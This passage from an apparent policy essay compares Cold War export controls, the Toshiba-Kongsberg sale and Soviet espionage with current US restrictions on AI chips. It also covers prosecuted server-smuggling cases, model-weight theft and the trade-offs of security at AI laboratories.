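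Artificial intelligence can help operators classify faint sounds. Stefanick found that it worked best when combined with knowledge of how the ocean carries sound, though performance still fell when the signal was weak compared with the noise. AI has advanced a great deal since he finished his analysis in early 2024, so his judgement of particular methods may be out of date. But better software cannot recover a signal that never reaches the hydrophone in usable form, and navies can also use it to make more convincing decoys.

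His other main argument is that the defender can use the same inventions more cheaply. Russia and China can put seabed sensors, mines and active sonar in waters near home, where they can repair the equipment and protect it with aircraft. Russia has been developing Surrogat, an uncrewed vehicle that imitates a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. An American submarine that chases one loses time and risks exposing itself.

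This argument is strongest for missile submarines that have already reached their patrol areas undetected. In the 1970s the Americans usually avoided having to search those areas by detecting the Soviet Yankee-class submarines on their way out. Stefanick accepts that following submarines from port in peacetime is still the most plausible method, but it requires a great many attack submarines. The US Navy had 96 in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and in a war over Taiwan it would also need them to sink ships and protect its aircraft carriers.

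## The case in arguments about AI secrets and chips, 2022–2026

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the equipment for making them. Writers who wanted to know whether such a policy could work turned to CoCom and its best-known failure, the Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sale. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the Dartmouth College political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025), opens with that sale.

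In their account, American analysts noticed advanced Soviet propellers in 1987, and an investigation then led to the two companies. That order is probably wrong, since the CIA's chronology begins with reports of machine tools in 1986. But their argument depends only on the machines having reached the Soviet Union, which nobody disputes.

### Three lessons from CoCom

Governments usually promise to restrict only a few important things, as when Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke of a "small yard" with a "high fence". Lind and Mastanduno's first lesson is that the list of restricted technologies grows, because many technologies have both civilian and military uses, officials are tempted to use the controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and no politician wants to look soft on a rival.

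Mastanduno gives an example in the Texas National Security Review podcast *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*. CoCom's members agreed to keep supercomputers from the Soviets. American officials then wanted to restrict personal computers too, because they worried that the Soviets could link many of them to get similar power. The allies objected that anyone could buy a personal computer on a street corner.

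The chip controls grew in much the same way. In October 2023 the Biden administration extended its licensing requirements to 43 more countries to stop Chinese firms from buying through foreign subsidiaries. In December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need. As the list grows, officials have more licences to check and more foreign companies have a reason to cheat.

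The list has also shrunk, which fits the lesson less well. In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell China its H20 chip, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that the administration has since relaxed controls on the more powerful H200, with a 25 per cent tariff. Lind and Mastanduno had expected the list to grow further under Trump, though they also warned that bargaining over controls would weaken them.

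Their second lesson is that technology gets past controls. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were working to obtain foreign technology, a hundred of them in Tokyo. The Pentagon calculated that these efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. The Pentagon wanted stricter controls, so it had a motive to exaggerate the loss.

One breach could also lead to another. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Toshiba Machine turned down earlier Soviet approaches but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar machines. France defended its own sales partly by arguing that CoCom "did not work very well".

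Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it made poor use of the foreign technology it obtained. Its factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. At one chemical plant, the managers made British suppliers change the instruction "open valve A" to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". Chinese companies compete on world markets and have been much better at learning from foreign technology. China now accounts for 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports, and its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has used older equipment to make chips that export controls were supposed to prevent it from making.

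Submarines fit this part of the argument poorly. The Soviet military had priority for money and engineers, as Lind and Mastanduno acknowledge, and it eventually built the Akula. China has a stronger economy than the Soviet Union had, but it has taken decades to make its nuclear submarines quiet. How well a country absorbs a technology seems to depend on the technology as well as the economy. In AI, China's record so far looks more like its record in solar cells than in submarines.

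The third lesson concerns allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said that her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their firms to fulfil the contracts. They resisted even though the Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. CoCom's members also met regularly and agreed on one list, whereas the United States now negotiates with each government separately. Chinese firms used the delay between American and allied announcements to stockpile equipment.

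Mastanduno says in the podcast that export controls are still worth the effort if the list of controlled items stays short and nobody expects more than a "modest contribution" to keeping ahead. Lind thinks the controls have given the United States some extra time, and asks whether it is using that time to invest in its own people and industry.

### A kinder verdict on CoCom

Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom, "for all intents and purposes", worked, but much of their evidence is about how badly its members enforced it. Of the 17 members, only the United States controlled what happened to its goods after the first foreign buyer resold them. Smugglers supplied the Soviets with computers and chipmaking equipment, but only the Toshiba case provoked a strong American response, partly because Americans feared Japanese competition. Galeev and Sastry write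 that the United States banned all Toshiba imports, but the 1988 sanctions stopped only those made by Toshiba Machine.

The best evidence for their verdict is that the Soviet computer industry never became competitive abroad. But the archives they cite also suggest that the Soviet Union allocated computers so badly that it could have fallen behind without an embargo. A truck factory, arms plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to get the same IBM computer, sometimes through rival intelligence services.

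The two pairs of writers agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over what counts as success. CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from being a dangerous military rival, but it may well have helped to preserve an American lead. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they accounted for two to five years of the lead in electronics. He was judging his own work, but the figure is modest enough to be believable.

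Galeev and Sastry's main proposal is to track chips after they leave the factory. CoCom's members usually lost track of goods once they had shipped them, so middlemen could use false papers to send them on to the Soviet bloc. The same problem affects AI chips, because the American agency that licenses exports does not know where the chips are. A registry would record each chip's owner, location and later sales.

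A registry would not have stopped the Toshiba sale, because Japanese officials already knew that the machines were going to Leningrad. Toshiba Machine had lied about what the machines could do. A registry would be more useful against people who send chips to a permitted country and then on to China. Prosecutors say most of today's smugglers do this.

### Smuggled servers

The largest current case involves Super Micro, an American maker of the servers that hold AI chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Wally Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker named Ting-Wei Sun. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the company repacked many of them in unmarked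 boxes and sent them to China. It allegedly sent about $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, so the accused allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Before an inspection by the Commerce Department, a security camera filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the dummies. The nine-axis milling machine in Leningrad had been passed off as a two-axis one on paper, whereas these empty cases had to deceive people who came to look at them.

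Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) counts four federal cases since November 2025, with eleven people charged and about $974 million in goods or payments. In one, a Florida company named as if it were an estate agency sent 400 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. In another, a Texas company labelled its chips "adapter modules". According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, that company and its owner have pleaded guilty, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. The newest case led to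 an arrest in October over $300 million worth of servers that allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

The $510 million total adds the value of servers to the size of bank transfers, and it includes only smugglers who were caught. It is still 18 times what the Soviets paid for Toshiba Machine's eight propeller machines, or perhaps six times after inflation. The comparison is better evidence of demand than of damage, because a shipyard needed only a few milling machines to supply a fleet with propellers, while an AI developer can always use more chips.

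Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would make companies verify that their chips remain in authorised places. Companies could send each chip a coded signal and use its response time to calculate the farthest away it could be. A replica would fail this test because it could not reply. Smugglers would then have to tamper with the chips themselves, which is harder than moving a label.

Such checks would not stop a Chinese company from using chips that stay where they are. Lind and Mastanduno quote an analyst who said in 2023 that Chinese firms could legally rent advanced chips from any cloud provider. American companies with Chinese owners have also leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS investigation summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The Soviets had no equivalent,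 because they could use a propeller machine only in a shipyard they controlled.

### Chips or methods

Chatham House argues that even perfect enforcement of chip export controls would not be enough. During the Cold War, it says, a country's computing power depended almost entirely on hardware. AI developers can now improve their models through better algorithms, and a country can benefit from using AI widely without having the very best model. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a strong and cheap model despite the restrictions. Chatham House would therefore add other controls, such as limits on who can use the best models and checks on customers who rent chips.

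Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has given this argument some support. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that better algorithms have been the main source of progress in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which is less than outsiders had estimated. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, made a similar point on social media, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

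In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous writer saw this as very bad news for any treaty that relies on monitoring large computing centres, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Another user replied that the figure covers most of Anthropic's models, so the most powerful ones could have used more.

Defenders of chip controls have a good answer in the same article, where Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers discover better methods by running experiments, which need chips, so a chip shortage also slows discovery. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls have limited what Chinese companies can do. An expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno thought a Chinese firm might need 3,000 of the weaker chips it could legally buy to match 1,000 of the best.

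Chips also affect how much a stolen method is worth. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help more as training runs get larger. In his invented example, a method makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the benefit grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power gets

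4 ÷ (4 ÷ 1.1)^(1/5) ≈ 3.1

so it still gains most of the benefit. On these numbers, a shortage of chips would protect a secret method only if the shortage were severe.

The strongest disagreement may be about timing. Lind and Mastanduno expect the contest with China to last decades and controls to weaken as China adapts. Someone who expects the most important advances in AI within a few years can accept their whole account of the history and still favour controls, because delaying China now would matter more than a leak in 2040.

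### What a thief gets

Lind and Mastanduno, Galeev and Sastry, and Chatham House all write about goods and how to stop them crossing borders. None of them discusses Walker in these works. This table and the comparisons with his spying that follow are inferences from the history.

| What leaks | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|
| Key list | The cipher machine and recordings of that day's messages |
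| Sonar manual | Engineers and factories that can act on it |
| Propeller-milling machine | A good propeller design, trained operators and servicing |
| AI chips | Electricity, software and engineers |
| Training method | Chips, data and people who can make it work |
| Model file | Enough chips to run it |

A finished AI model is mainly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model at once, without knowing how it was trained. Stealing it is comparable to stealing a finished submarine along with its crew. The Soviets never bought or stole anything so easy to use, since Walker's keys and the milling machines were useful only to people with the right skills.

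Such a file is also easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Chinese hackers took more than half that much data from a US Navy contractor in 2018. At a gigabit per second, sending the model anywhere in the world would take a little over two hours. It would barely fit in the memory of one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. The thief could then run one copy, but serving millions of customers would take many more chips.

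The methods behind a model resemble quieting more closely. Developers improve their models through many adjustments to data, training and software, much as the US Navy quieted its submarines. Some of what they learn fits in a few pages of notes, but the rest is tacit knowledge about which experiments are worth running and why a training run has gone wrong. A company can get that knowledge by hiring the people who have it, which the Soviet Union could seldom do. Galeev and Sastry note that Chinese firms have recruited specialists from ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

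Recent thefts have involved methods and designs. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems that held the models. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems. Like Walker, who had copied papers, Ding left the originals in place. Prosecutors said he had copied text from company files into a notes program, turned the notes into new documents and uploaded them to a personal account.

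Sometimes a rival only needs to learn that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering. The company showed that longer reasoning gave better results, but hid the full reasoning and did not publish its training method. DeepSeek's R1 reached the same level 130 days later. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, and OpenAI suspected it of training on the output of OpenAI's models, so nobody can say how much the announcement helped. Every other developer did at least learn from it that the approach was worth the money. The Soviet Navy may have learned something similar from Walker, if it concluded from his papers that the Americans could follow a submarine for weeks.

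### A lead of three months

The 130-day figure comes from Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* measures the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that scored as well, then counts the days between them. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its files came out a month earlier.

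Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six or seven months for hacking and other computer-security skills. All these figures probably understate the leaders' advantage, because companies test their best models privately before releasing them.

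The Soviets took about 17 years to match Thresher's quiet machinery, more than 60 times as long as 93 days. A spy who delivered only twice a year, as Walker did, would therefore be of limited use to an AI developer, which might be able to download something as good by the time a stolen file arrived. A hacker who could send each new file the same day would be far more valuable, because the developer would keep up with the leader for as long as the access lasted.

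Much of the catching up in AI requires no theft. Researchers publish many of their methods, change employers and work on the same problems in competing laboratories, so two groups often find the same answer within months of each other. Most AI secrets probably lose their value much sooner than secrets about submarine quieting did. A quieting secret could stay valuable for a decade because American designers faced one serious competitor, which for years did not try very hard to make its submarines quieter.

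However, Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included everything needed to reproduce the model's training data. A company can use a downloaded model, and even retrain it, but the download does not show how to build the next one.

A short lead may be too brief to justify expensive secrecy, or it may be more worth protecting because a single theft could wipe it out. Which is right depends mostly on what a developer could do with three months. If AI is speeding up AI research, a small lead might grow into a large one before anyone else caught up. Submarine fleets offer no precedent for that, because a quiet submarine does not help much in designing a quieter one.

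### Guarding a laboratory

The case for military-grade security is that a company could spend a fortune training a model and then lose the whole model in an afternoon to a government that had spent almost nothing. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways of stealing a model's weights and described five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to stop most attacks by the most capable governments. It doubted that companies could reach that level without government help.

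The size of the file gives its owner one advantage. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its models. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take

8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

to get out, by coincidence exactly Raschka's gap. A real limit would have to be looser, since the company also has to send answers to its customers. It would do nothing to protect a method that fits on a page.

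Walker passed the Navy's screening and audits for years, which shows that military security can fail to catch an insider. An AI laboratory could adopt the later remedy, two-person control, by requiring two people to approve any copy of a model file. It could also let most researchers use a model without handling its weights. Methods are harder to compartmentalize, because researchers have to discuss them to improve them.

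Restricting information too tightly within an organization can slow the leader down, as the Navy found when intelligence staff kept SOSUS data from the fleet. An AI company whose researchers cannot read one another's results would probably repeat many failed experiments, and if its rivals are only three months behind, the delay could end its lead.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company is doing. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to study how far AI was accelerating the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the missing details could help other developers. That may well be true, but readers have to trust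 conclusions they cannot check.

Companies can sometimes publish a result while keeping the method secret. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a chart of how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training. He suggested that laboratories could use such figures to agree on when to pause until they understood their models better. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own chart. Both charts show competitors what performance is possible, but not how to train a model.
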